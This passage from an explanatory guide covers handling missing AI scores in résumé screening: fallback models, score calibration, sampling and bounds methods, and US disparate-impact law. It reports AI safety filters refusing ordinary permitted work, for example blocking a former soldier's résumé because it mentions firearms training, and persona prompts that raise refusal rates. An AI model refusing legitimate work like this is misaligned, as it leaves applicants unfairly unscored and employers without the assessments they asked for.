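After a switch, Anthropic usually sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably decline again. These replies have no switch marker, because no model declined in that turn, so the software has to check the list of attempts in the reply to see that the fallback model answered.

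This matters if the employer asks about five criteria one at a time in a single conversation. If the classifier declines the third question, the first two marks come from one model and the other three probably come from another. A single reply can also mix models if the employer streams it, receiving the text piece by piece. When a classifier stops a streamed reply partway, the fallback model continues from the partial text. Without streaming, the fallback model starts again, so one model produces the whole score.

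For some requests that need extra safety checks, OpenAI also lets users retry with a faster model. It cautions that this model may be less capable of handling complex requests.

### Putting two models' scores on one scale

A fallback model provides a real assessment when the main model gives none, but it may give higher or lower scores than the main model would. Suppose the employer shortlists everyone who scores at least 70. Its main model, A, refuses to score the soldier's résumé, and the fallback model, B, gives it 68. To compare the models, the employer has both score 200 résumés that neither refuses. A's scores average 66 and B's average 61, so the soldier's 68 from B is equivalent to about 73 from A, which is enough for the shortlist.

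Adding five points to every score from B works only if the gap is about the same for weak and strong applicants. If A spreads its scores more widely, the employer can match both the average and the spread:

Equivalent score = A's average + (A's spread ÷ B's spread) × (B's score − B's average)

Suppose the standard deviation is 12 for A and 8 for B. An applicant with 64 from B gets 66 + 1.5 × 3 = 70.5 from this formula and makes the shortlist. Adding five points would give 69, and the applicant would miss it.

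There is a further difficulty, because the 200 résumés exclude everyone whom A refused. If A mostly refuses people who mention firearms, the employer should check whether the gap between the models is different for that group:

| Résumés that both models answered | Number | A's average | B's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention firearms | 40 | 70 | 61 | 9 |
| Do not | 160 | 65 | 61 | 4 |
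| All | 200 | 66 | 61 | 5 |

The nine-point gap is the better guide for the soldier, whose score rises from 68 to 77 when it is added. This still assumes that the 40 résumés resemble the ones A refused. If A refuses every résumé that mentions firearms, the employer can't compare A's and B's scores on those résumés. It could instead ask recruiters to score some of them, along with some that don't mention firearms, to see whether B undervalues firearms experience.

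Calibration corrects a consistent difference between models but doesn't make the second model more accurate. If A and B often disagree about who is stronger, B's corrected scores will still rank many individuals in the wrong order. In the voter study, for example, adding labels from a second tool corrected the age gap but made the error in party registration worse.

The employer could avoid calibration by having B score everyone, or at least everyone near the cutoff, so that their scores are all on the same scale. This takes more calls, and it is a poor choice if A is much more accurate than B.

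A correction also goes out of date when either model changes. If the employer lets Anthropic choose the fallback, Anthropic may change its recommendation and start sending refused résumés to a model that the employer has never compared with A. The employer can prevent this by naming the fallback model itself.

### Sending the case to a person

A recruiter can read a résumé that every model refuses, and can phone the applicant if something is unclear. But if reading a résumé properly takes ten minutes, 70 unscored résumés take about 12 hours. If a provider's outage leaves 5,000 unscored, one recruiter would need more than 20 weeks to read them. The software should therefore retry technical failures before sending anything to a person.

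Even a small shortage of reviewers creates delay. Suppose 12 unscored résumés arrive each working day and the recruiter can read only 10. After 30 working days, 60 are waiting, and a new one will wait six working days. If the employer fills jobs as soon as it finds suitable people, a strong applicant can lose a job because their résumé was in the slower queue. The employer can prevent this by not making offers until the recruiter has read the unscored résumés that arrived by the same date as the scored ones it is considering.

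When recruiters can't read every résumé, they will be tempted to choose the easy ones. Reading them in random order gives every applicant the same chance of being read and, as explained below, provides an estimate for the whole group.

A reviewer may also draw conclusions from the missing score. A recruiter who sees "blocked by safety filter" beside the former soldier's name might suspect that the soldier is dangerous, even though the filter only reacted to a line about firearms training. In a loose parallel from surveys, AAPOR cites research in which listening to a recording of the first refusal did not help interviewers get an interview and, if anything, made it less likely.

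An employer can reduce this risk by hiding why the score is missing until the recruiter has recorded a rating. Mixing some scored résumés into the pile, with their scores hidden, keeps the recruiter from knowing which applicants the model refused. But the recruiter still needs to know about practical problems, such as a scan with missing pages, so that someone can ask the applicant for another copy.

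### Hiding an uncertain prediction or flagging it

Software sometimes withholds a model's prediction because the model's confidence is low. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to handle low-confidence predictions when a person makes the final decision. The person either decides without seeing the prediction ("selective abstention") or sees it with a yellow flag that warns of uncertainty ("selective friction").

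They measure uncertainty with entropy. If p is the probability that the model gives to one of two outcomes:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 1 when p is 50% and falls to 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. A threshold of 0.9 would catch every prediction with p between about 32% and 68%.

One of their two hypothetical cases is a bank that uses a model to predict whether people will repay loans. Members of groups that lenders have historically excluded may have incomplete credit records, so the model is more often uncertain about them. When the model abstains, these applicants wait longer, and their result depends more on which loan officer they get. The officer also lacks a prediction that might have helped, even if it was uncertain.

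Friction keeps every applicant in the same process, but the flag can also do harm. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about cases where the model's output favours granting a loan but the officer sees the flag and refuses it. If officers do this more often to one group, the flag hurts the people it was supposed to protect. They cite evidence that most human overrides of a model are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. A few decision-makers do better than the model, but nobody has a reliable way to identify them in advance.

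Sargeant and colleagues compare abstention with friction mainly on legal grounds. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone can still be unlawful indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. They argue that abstention would be hard to justify this way, because an organisation could instead recalibrate the model, set different thresholds for different groups or use friction. They conclude that friction is legally preferable, but they ran no experiment and leave open whether it leads to better decisions.

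UK data protection law gives people the right to contest a significant decision and to ask for human intervention if nobody was meaningfully involved in making it. An organisation that adds a reviewer might not have to offer these rights, even if the reviewer approves nearly everything. Sargeant and colleagues therefore recommend recording how uncertain the model was, whether the reviewer agreed with it, and why.

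Their argument applies to an employer that hides low-confidence scores, because the employer could show them with a warning instead. It is less useful in the former soldier's case, because the model refused and produced no prediction to flag.

### Following up a random sample

An employer that wants to know about its unscored applicants as a group can have recruiters read a random sample of their résumés. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published this method for surveys in 1946. According to Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, it began with cheap postal questionnaires for everyone in a survey. Interviewers then visited a random sample of the people who hadn't replied, which cost much more per person.

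Suppose a model scores 900 of 1,000 applicants, with an average of 62. Recruiters then score 20 of the other 100, chosen at random and marked on the model's scale, and these average 72. Each of the 20 stands for five unscored applicants:

Estimated average = (900 × 62 + 5 × 20 × 72) ÷ 1,000 = 63.0

Adding the 20 scores without the extra weight would give 62.2, because the unscored applicants would make up only 20 of 920 cases instead of 100 of 1,000.

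The estimate is quite precise. If the missing scores have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the overall average is:

(100 ÷ 1,000) × (10 ÷ √20) × √(1 − 20 ÷ 100) = 0.2

The first term is small because only a tenth of the scores are missing. The last term reflects the fact that the recruiters read a fifth of the unscored résumés.

Thompson and colleagues contrast taking a random sample with chasing "quick wins", the people who seem easiest to persuade and most like those who have already answered. If the recruiters instead picked the 20 shortest résumés and those averaged 64, the estimate would be 62.2, and the employer would wrongly conclude that the gaps hardly mattered.

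The original method assumes that everyone in the follow-up sample answers, as Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024), in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*, point out. In practice many people refuse again. Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, gives an example close to that US survey's real design. Of 5,000 eligible households, 2,500 respond at first. Interviewers pursue a random half of the rest, or 1,250 households, and 500 of those respond. Each of the 500 counts twice, so the weighted response rate is:

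(2,500 + 2 × 500) ÷ 5,000 = 70%

The other 30% remains unknown. Surveys can sometimes do better. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* reports a follow-up response rate above 90% after the researchers offered money and shortened the questionnaire. An employer has an easier task because it already has the résumés and pays recruiters to read them.

In the 2004 survey, the people who answered only in the follow-up did not differ significantly from the others by sex or race, but they were more likely to have a college degree, a high income and a full-time job. An employer that compared its scored and unscored applicants only by sex and race could miss differences like these.

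Later analysis also has to account for the sampling. Mather and colleagues studied a Canadian survey that telephoned a random 75% of people who hadn't answered online, and 50% in a later round. In their simulations, when the analysis ignored this sampling, some estimates became more biased as the share telephoned fell. Giving extra weight to people who answered after the calls began prevented most of that increase. The weighting could not remove bias caused by unrecorded traits, such as how busy people were.

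Answers sometimes arrive late for cases outside the sample. For example, the provider might fix its filter so that the model can now score some of the 80 résumés the recruiters didn't read. If the recruiters scored all 20 résumés in the sample, the new scores should strictly stay out of the estimated average, because the 20 already represent the other 80. Thompson and colleagues note that many survey managers find it "extremely distasteful" to discard real answers. The managers therefore include them and accept a small bias. The employer should still use the new scores for hiring decisions, since they describe particular applicants.

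The follow-up sample can show whether the other 80 applicants' résumés are worth reading, though it doesn't give those applicants scores. If five of the 20 deserve an interview, the best estimate is that 25 of the 100 do, although the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 47. The employer could then expect to find about 20 more good candidates by reading the other 80 résumés, which would take roughly 13 hours.

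## Bounding the effect of what stays unknown

Some answers are still missing after every retry and fallback. The recruiters may run out of time, or a researcher may have only the stored scores and no résumés. It is then impossible to tell from the recorded data whether the answers are missing at random (MAR) or not at random (MNAR). But the number of missing answers limits how much they can change a result, and the economist Charles Manski has developed methods based on that limit.

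### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a model has to pass or fail 1,000 applicants. It answers for 900 of them and passes 360, or 40%. If it would have failed all of the other 100, its pass rate for the whole group is 36%. If it would have passed all 100, the rate is 46%. The true rate must lie between these two figures, whatever caused the missing answers.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives such bounds from the law of total probability:

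P(pass) = P(pass | answered) × P(answered) + P(pass | missing) × P(missing)

In the example, this is 0.40 × 0.90 plus an unknown probability times 0.10. That probability lies between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0.36 and 0.46. The distance between the bounds always equals the share of missing cases.

The same reasoning works for any score with a fixed range. In the earlier example where a filter mostly blocked the strongest guards, 800 applicants had scores averaging 55.3 and 200 had none. Giving all 200 a score of 0 and then a score of 100 bounds the overall average between 44.2 and 64.2, a range that includes the true average of 60. A quantity without limits, such as the salary an applicant hopes for, has no such bounds.

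The bounds cover only the uncertainty from missing answers. If the 1,000 applicants are a random sample from a larger pool, sampling error widens the range to roughly 33% to 49%. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error but not the ten-point gap between the bounds. Wrong answers add further error if the employer wants to know how many applicants are really qualified.

Statisticians have known about this approach since the 1950s but rarely used it. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran applied it to surveys in 1953 and then gave it up because the results were so conservative. Manski replies that when the bounds are wide, researchers should accept weaker conclusions than they would like. Cochran's objection matters little for a pipeline that leaves 1% of cases unanswered, but much more for the North Carolina voter study, where Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled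 only about half the sample. Even if all its labels had been correct, the bounds on the share of Black voters would have run from about 6% to 57%.

### Comparing two groups

Bounds become wider when an employer compares groups, because each group has its own gaps. Suppose the model passes 20% of the applicants it answers for in both group A and group B, but gives no answer for 2% of group A and 10% of group B:

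| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, as a share of the whole group | 19.6% | 18% |
| Missing | 2% | 10% |
| Bounds on the pass rate | 19.6% to 21.6% | 18% to 28% |

A minus B could be as low as 19.6 − 28 = −8.4 points or as high as 21.6 − 18 = +3.6 points. The answered cases suggest no difference, but the model could favour either group.

These bounds describe what the model would have decided if it had always answered. If the software rejects every applicant for whom the model gave no answer, the employer knows the actual pass rates exactly. They are 19.6% in group A and 18% in group B.

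The extremes also require that every missing applicant in one group would have passed and every missing applicant in the other would have failed. If the missing applicants in both groups would have passed at the same unknown rate, A minus B must lie between −6.4 and +1.6 points.

Sometimes a decision cannot wait for a narrower range. Suppose an employer can keep only one of two recruitment agencies, A and B. Manski favours a rule called minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. The pass rate could be up to 8.4 points lower with A than with B, or up to 3.6 points lower with B than with A, so the employer would keep B under this rule. A more cautious employer might compare the lowest possible pass rates instead, and would keep A. Minimax regret has an awkward side effect here, since it favours B only because so many of B's applicants have no answer.

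### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

An employer usually knows something about the applicants for whom the model gave no answer. For example, it might know that the filter tends to block experienced guards. If it assumes that these applicants would pass at least as often as the others, the bounds narrow from 36–46% to 40–46% in the example of 1,000 applicants.

Researchers may also know that some gaps are harmless. In a drug trial, one patient may leave because they are moving house, and another because of side effects that may also raise the risk of diabetes. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, call a gap "informative" if its cause may be linked to the outcome, as with the side effects. Researchers often cannot tell which gaps are informative, but they may be able to put an upper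 limit on the share that are.

In an invented trial from Rubinstein and colleagues, a treatment raises the risk of a bad outcome by about 17 percentage points, and 21% of outcomes are missing. An analyst who treats all the missing outcomes as uninformative estimates an increase of 13.5 points. The worst-case bounds run from −7 to 35 points, so the treatment might be protective. If the analyst knows that two-thirds of the missing outcomes are informative, the range narrows to between just below 0 and about 28 points. If the analyst also knows that the patients with informative missing outcomes had at least as high a risk as similar patients with recorded outcomes, the range is about 4 to 26 points, which rules out a protective effect.

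*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds. Here is such a report for groups A and B:

| Assumption | Group A | Group B | A minus B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6–21.6% | 18–28% | −8.4 to +3.6 |
| Missing applicants pass at least as often as answered ones | 20–21.6% | 20–28% | −8.0 to +1.6 |
| At most half of each group's gaps are informative | 19.8–20.8% | 19–24% | −4.2 to +1.8 |
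| Both of these | 20–20.8% | 20–24% | −4.0 to +0.8 |
| All gaps are missing at random (MAR) | 20% | 20% | 0 |

Only the MAR assumption gives a single answer, so an employer that reports "no difference" is relying on it. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger. Manski considers MAR rarely credible unless researchers created the gaps by random assignment. The third row can be easier to justify for a pipeline that records the cause of each gap than for most trials, because the records show which gaps were timeouts.

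Another way to narrow bounds is to combine several sets. Manski gives an example in which data on three doctors' patients put the survival rate between 40% and 70%, between 20% and 60%, and between 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must lie between 50% and 60%, the only range that fits all three. An employer could create similar conditions by randomly splitting its applicants between two safety settings that block different résumés. Random assignment makes it reasonable to assume that both halves are equally strong, apart from chance differences. The model would also have to mark résumés by the same standard under both settings.

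Having recruiters read some of the unanswered résumés narrows the bounds without any assumption about the missing answers. If recruiters who apply the same standard as the model read 60 of the 100 unanswered résumés and pass 30, the bounds narrow from 36–46% to 39–43%.

### Delta adjustment and the tipping point

Bounds allow for implausible extremes, such as every missing applicant passing. Delta adjustment lets an analyst try milder assumptions. It starts from the values estimated for the missing cases under MAR and shifts them by a chosen amount, δ. In the guards example, the MAR estimate of the overall average was 57. Adding one point to each of the 200 missing scores raises that average by 0.2, so a δ of 15 brings it to the true figure of 60.

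For a yes-or-no result, adding points could push a probability above 100%, so analysts shift the log-odds instead:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) for missing cases = log(p ÷ (1 − p)) for similar answered cases + δ

*Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* (Leacy, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to a health survey of 34,446 adults in Zambia, 31.8% of whom had no HIV test result. People who already know they are HIV-positive may refuse a test to avoid revealing it. In the survey, 42% of men who said they were positive refused, compared with 29% of men who said they were negative. The paper therefore tried a range of values for δ, up to one that made the odds of HIV five times as high among untested people as among similar tested people.

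They also let δ depend on what people had said about their last test. This makes sense because 97% of the women who said they were positive and took the test did test positive, which leaves little doubt about those who said the same but refused. There was much more doubt about people who would not disclose their last result. To choose realistic values of δ, the researchers used expert opinion and a study in Malawi that had offered people tests in three consecutive years, so earlier results were available for some who later refused. An employer could choose values in a similar way if it has old résumés that the model refused and recruiters scored.

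The tipping point is the δ at which the conclusion changes. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, a guide for research that uses patients' own reports of their health, advises judging it against the smallest difference that matters in practice. For groups A and B, suppose the employer decided in advance that pass rates within two points of each other count as equal. The table keeps group A's missing applicants at a 20% pass rate and varies group B's:

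| Pass rate of B's missing applicants | Odds, compared with B's answered applicants | B's overall pass rate | A minus B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 18% | +2.0 |
| 20% | The same | 20% | 0 |
| 33% | 2 times | 21.3% | −1.3 |
| 40% | 2.7 times | 22% | −2.0 |
| 50% | 4 times | 23% | −3.0 |

If more than 40% of B's missing applicants would have passed, the employer can no longer call the two rates equal. This tipping point corresponds to a δ of about 1. Even if all of B's missing applicants would have failed, the difference cannot exceed two points.

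Whether 40% is plausible depends on evidence from outside the table. A rate that high would be surprising if timeouts caused the gaps, but not if a filter had blocked the most experienced guards. Recruiters can also check a random sample. If they read 30 of B's missing résumés and pass six, the true rate is probably between about 8% and 39%, and the top of that range is just below the tipping point.

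The result also depends on which cases the analyst shifts. *Effects of the Digital App*, a trial of software for people with mild cognitive impairment, added the same δ to both groups. When two groups have equal shares missing, adding the same δ to both cannot change the estimated difference. In the employer's example the shares differ, so a common shift still changes the estimated difference, but shifting both groups equally moves the tipping point from 40% to 45%. Letting δ differ between groups is safer, as the guide on patients' reports suggests.

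An analyst can also calculate the tipping point, which is the share of informative gaps at which there could be no effect. In Rubinstein and colleagues' invented trial, the formulas put it at about 65%.

### Narrowing bounds with another model's predictions

*Partial Identification under Missing Data Using Weak Shadow Variables from Pretrained Models* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) uses a language model to narrow the bounds when answers are missing not at random (MNAR). Its main example is customer ratings, which very pleased or very angry customers may be the most likely to leave. The model assesses how well each customer's conversation with the company went, including the conversations of customers who left no rating.

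The method assumes that, among customers with the same satisfaction and recorded details, the model's judgment is unrelated to whether they left a rating. The judgment can be inaccurate, as long as it is inaccurate in the same way for customers who left a rating and those who didn't.

In the example of 1,000 applicants, suppose a second model reads every résumé and recommends 80% of those the first model passed and 30% of those it failed. It also recommends 55 of the 100 applicants without an answer. If the assumption holds, the same 80% and 30% apply to those 100. The only mix that produces 55 recommendations is 50 who would have passed and 50 who would have failed, because 0.8 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 55. The bounds then shrink to a single figure, an overall pass rate of 41%. With a five-point rating and a rough judgment, many mixes usually fit, so the result is a range. A judgment unrelated to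 the rating would not narrow the bounds.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Independent readers had already rated every conversation from 1 to 5, so the true average was known. The researchers had language models play customers with different personalities and estimate how likely each was to leave a rating. They then hid ratings according to those estimates. The first version of the paper reports that the method narrowed the intervals by 75–83%. A revised version reports about 89%, from an average width of 2.05 points to 0.23.

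These are large gains, but the missing ratings were simulated, and real customers may not leave ratings for other reasons. The ratings were also unusually uniform, with 69% of the conversations rated 4. In the most promising prompts, the model was told to act as a neutral auditor and judge whether the customer's problem was solved. Prompts that described the customer's personality could violate the assumption, because personality also affects who leaves a rating.

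A résumé pipeline could also break the assumption. If the first model's filter blocks résumés that mention firearms, and the second model marks them down, the second model's recommendations will be too low for the missing applicants. The employer could record which résumés mention firearms and do the calculation separately for those that do and those that don't, but only if the first model answered some that do. The method also lets the analyst set how badly the assumption might fail, and a higher setting widens the range.

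### Why agreement between analyses is not proof

Researchers often handle missing answers in several ways and check whether the result changes. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) did this in *GYROval*, a study of the cultural values that language models express. They gave twenty models 224 scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, and ranked the models by how often they chose the more secular or more emancipative one. They then tested whether the ranking held when they changed the model's role, the topic, the language or the randomness of the replies. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and close to 0 when many rankings are unrelated.

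In the main English runs, 2,658 of 148,500 answers (1.8%) were unusable, mostly because they were blank or unreadable. The main analysis excludes them. Filling the gaps with the most common answer to the same question changed W by at most 0.0051. The conclusions held in all 48 analyses, which also varied other choices, such as how to average the answers and whether to keep a duplicated question.

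However, the rerun filled only 1,518 of the 2,658 gaps. The other 1,140 match the 38 cases in which a model gave no usable answer to a question in any of its 30 attempts, so there was presumably no most common answer to copy. These gaps are the most likely to be related to the question.

The missing answers are probably too few to change the broad ranking, but they could matter for individual models. YandexGPT never answered 11 questions, so the worst-case bounds on its overall score are about five points apart. The twenty models' scores span about 29 points, an average of 1.5 points between neighbours, so five points could move a model in the middle by several places. Didenko and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences in the middle of the ranking.

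Many analyses can give similar results because they share an assumption. Excluding missing answers and replacing them with the most common answer both assume that the missing answers resemble the recorded ones, and varying the other choices does not test this assumption. In the guards example, filling in the average for scored guards, weighting by job and multiple imputation all gave an average of about 57, when the true average was 60. A fourth method that adjusted only for job would have been wrong by about the same amount.

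A better test includes analyses that assume the missing answers differ from the observed ones. For GYROval, two more runs would bound each model's score. One would count every missing answer as the more secular or more emancipative option, and the other would count every missing answer as the opposite option.

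## A hiring shortlist worked through

An employer that can only put bounds on a pass rate still has to decide whom to interview. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, and can interview 100 of them. The groups are equally qualified, meaning that their scores would have the same distribution if the model scored everyone. The top 100 would then include about 60 people from A and 40 from B, which is 10% of each group.

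The model gives no score to 2% of group A and 10% of group B, which is 12 people in A and 40 in B, or 52 in total. The other 948 applicants have scores, 588 in A and 360 in B. Assume for now that missing scores are unrelated to how strong an applicant is.

### The same 52 gaps, handled differently

If the software ranks unscored applicants last, all 100 interviews go to the 948 people with scores. Each of them has a 10.5% chance of an interview on average, so group A gets 62 interviews and group B gets 38. If the software ranks unscored applicants first, all 52 of them get an interview and the other 948 compete for the remaining 48. BigQuery sorts missing scores last by default and Snowflake sorts them first, so the choice of database could determine whether unscored applicants get interviews.

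An analyst might also drop the 52 unscored applicants from the count. The same people get interviews as when unscored applicants rank last, but the analyst divides by the number of scored applicants instead of the number who applied.

| Treatment of the 52 | Interviews, A | Interviews, B | Rate, A | Rate, B | Lower rate ÷ higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked last | 62 | 38 | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.92 |
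| Ranked first | 42 | 58 | 7.0% | 14.6% | 0.48 |
| Ranked last, then dropped from the count | 62 | 38 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.00 |
| Scored by recruiters to the model's standard | 60 | 40 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 |

The third row looks as fair as the fourth, although group B gets two fewer interviews. The 10.5% figures are correct for people with scores, but they leave out everyone whose score is missing.

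Group totals also understate the harm to individuals. If the model had scored everyone, about five of the 52 would have earned an interview, one in A and four in B. When the software ranks them last, their places go to the next-highest scorers, about three in A and two in B. Group B ends up with two fewer interviews, but four of its members lose one they would have earned.

Ranking the 52 first has a larger effect. About 47 of them get interviews they would not have gotten if they had been scored, and everyone else's chance of an interview falls from 10.5% to 5.1%. Group A is hurt most because it has few unscored members.

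If the employer had set the 5% error limit described earlier, and BigQuery counted refusals as failures, the 52 gaps in 1,000 rows (5.2%) would stop the query. With 49 gaps, the query would finish normally, and the employer might not notice them.

### Having recruiters read the 52 résumés

A recruiter would take about nine hours to review the 52 résumés at ten minutes each. If the recruiter applies the same standard as the model, about five of the 52 earn an interview and each group's interview rate returns to 10%.

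If the recruiter is stricter than the model, group B recovers only part of its loss. Suppose unscored applicants are half as likely to get an interview from the recruiter as they would have been from the model. Group A then gets 61 interviews and group B gets 39. This split is closer to equal than the one produced by ranking the 52 last, but the strictness still mainly affects group B, because most of the résumés the recruiter reads are from that group.

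If the employer can't put the recruiter's marks on the model's scale, it can reserve five of the 100 interviews for the best of the 52 unscored applicants. The recruiter then only has to compare the 52 with each other. This also gives each group an interview rate of about 10%, but it assumes that the unscored applicants are about as strong as everyone else. If a filter has blocked the most experienced guards, five interviews are too few.

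### When the four-fifths comparison detects the gap

Four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially worse result for that group.

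When unscored applicants rank last, the ratio depends only on coverage. If *s* is the chance of an interview for someone with a score, *a* is the share of group A without one, and *b* is the share of group B without one, then:

Rate for B ÷ rate for A = *s*(1 − *b*) ÷ *s*(1 − *a*) = (1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

With *a* at 2%, the ratio falls below 0.8 only when *b* exceeds 21.6%. The model would have to leave at least 87 of the 400 people in group B without a score, a rate almost 11 times that of group A. A much smaller gap is enough when unscored applicants rank first:

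| Share of B without a score | Ratio if ranked last | Ratio if ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4% | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 22% | just under 0.80 | 0.09 |

The two columns differ because only one applicant in ten gets an interview. Ranking an unscored applicant last lowers their chance of an interview from 10% to zero, while ranking them first raises it to 100%. The comparison is therefore weakest for the treatment that harms unscored applicants.

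The result changes if refusals depend on how strong the applicants are. Suppose the filter tends to block group B's stronger applicants, so that ten of the group's 40 unscored members, rather than four, would have earned an interview. If the software ranks all 40 last, the ratio falls to 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold, although the model still leaves only 10% of the group unscored. If the filter mostly blocks weak applicants, the ratio stays closer to 1.

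The guidelines also allow agencies to treat a smaller difference as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. The difference between the interview rates, 10.3% and 9.5%, wouldn't qualify, because it is less than half its standard error and chance could easily produce it. The refusal rates, 2% and 10%, differ by more than five standard errors. An employer that compares the shares left unscored will find the problem from this one round of hiring, but comparing interview rates probably won't reveal it.

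### Refusals in hiring tests

No published study seems to have measured how often a model refuses to score applicants in a hiring system that an employer uses. The 2% and 10% in the example are therefore assumptions. Experiments show that refusal rates in hiring tasks can be far lower or far higher, depending on the model and its instructions.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six open models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each job, they asked the model which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", to call for an interview. Five models declined to choose in at most 1.5% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B declined in 5.88%.

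The researchers then told Llama 3.1 to answer as a person with a particular personality. Some of these personas raised the refusal rate sharply:

| Persona | Declined to choose | Share of choices that went to the woman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.88% | 41.0% |
| Low agreeableness | 63.95% | 11.0% |
| Low conscientiousness | 26.60% | 47.8% |
| Low emotional stability | 25.15% | 44.6% |
| High extraversion | 0.75% | 43.8% |
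| High conscientiousness | 0.69% | 23.1% |

The stated reasons varied with the persona. With low agreeableness, the model often wrote objections to favouring an applicant on the basis of gender. With low conscientiousness, it wrote replies such as "Can't be bothered", and with low emotional stability, it wrote that the thought of an interview was stressful.

Asking the model to answer as a historical figure had a similar effect. It declined to answer 98.81% of the time as Adolf Hitler and 57.41% as Joseph Stalin, but less than 1% as William Shakespeare or Elvis Presley. Few employers would use those prompts, but many might tell a model to act as a tough or sceptical recruiter, and they should check whether this changes how many applicants get a score.

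The last column of the table leaves out refusals, which matters most for the low-agreeableness persona. This persona chose a candidate for only 36% of the advertisements, and it chose the woman in 11.0% of those cases. If it had chosen a candidate for every advertisement, it could have chosen the woman in anywhere from 4% of cases (if it chose the man each time it had refused) to 68% (if it chose the woman each time). The 11.0% figure is therefore weak evidence that the persona prefers men in general.

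Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi suggest that their figures for how much the models steer men and women into different jobs are probably upper limits, because counting refusals would reduce the difference. That is reasonable only if both candidates stay under consideration after a refusal.

These rates do not estimate how often a model would refuse to score one applicant. The candidates differed only in gender, so declining to choose was arguably the right answer. Castleman found that many models fail to decline when candidates are equal. The count of refusals was also rough, because the software looked for "Mr." or "Ms." in the reply and recorded a refusal if it found both or neither. A reply that mentioned both candidates before choosing one would therefore count as a refusal.

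Some hiring systems rank résumés with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Résumés whose numbers are closer to those of the job advertisement rank higher. The model doesn't write replies, so this stage can't produce a written refusal.

Every résumé then gets a rank, but the ranks can be unstable. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four embedding models in a pipeline based on interviews with companies that use language models for hiring. When they changed the first name on a résumé to one associated with another gender or race, 45.75% of résumés in the top five dropped out of it on average. For the top 100, more than 12% dropped out with every model.

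Changes unrelated to race or gender, such as typing errors, sometimes had comparable effects, so part of this is general instability. On a shortlist of 100, more people could still lose their interviews because of it than the five who lose theirs in the example when unscored applicants are ranked last. An employer that switches to an embedding model to get a score for every applicant should test the model for this problem.

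### US law on a discriminatory step

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It can apply to a hiring practice that has a disparate impact, meaning that the practice disadvantages one group, even unintentionally. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

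Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law. A rule that ranks unscored applicants last would be hard to defend by Burrows's test, because the model's refusal to score an applicant measures nothing about that applicant. In the former soldier's case, the refusal may even result from experience that the job calls for.

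Before that question arises, someone has to show that the practice has a disparate impact. The Uniform Guidelines start with the final result of the whole selection process, which they call the "bottom line". If that result shows an adverse impact, the employer should evaluate each component (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If it doesn't, agencies usually won't ask for that. With a ratio of 0.92, the employer in the example would normally pass this stage and might never examine the scoring step.

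The guidelines define a selection rate as a proportion of applicants. Someone who applied but got no score is still an applicant, so the calculation that leaves out the 52 people does not fit the definition.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court limited an employer's ability to defend a test by pointing to a fair final result. Connecticut required employees to pass a written test before being considered for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of White candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 22.9% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the White candidates, and argued that this result was a defense against any complaint about the test.

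The Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. The majority held that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, so promoting some Black employees did not excuse a discriminatory barrier that had stopped others. The dissenting justices replied that a disparate impact claim is about a group's treatment, so the group's final result should count.

Suppose the employer in the example notices that group B is two interviews short and interviews two more scored members of that group. The rates are now equal, but the four unscored people who would have earned an interview still don't have one. Under *Teal*, the equal rates would not be a defence if the scoring step itself had a disparate impact. Choosing the two extra people because of their race or sex could itself be unlawful.

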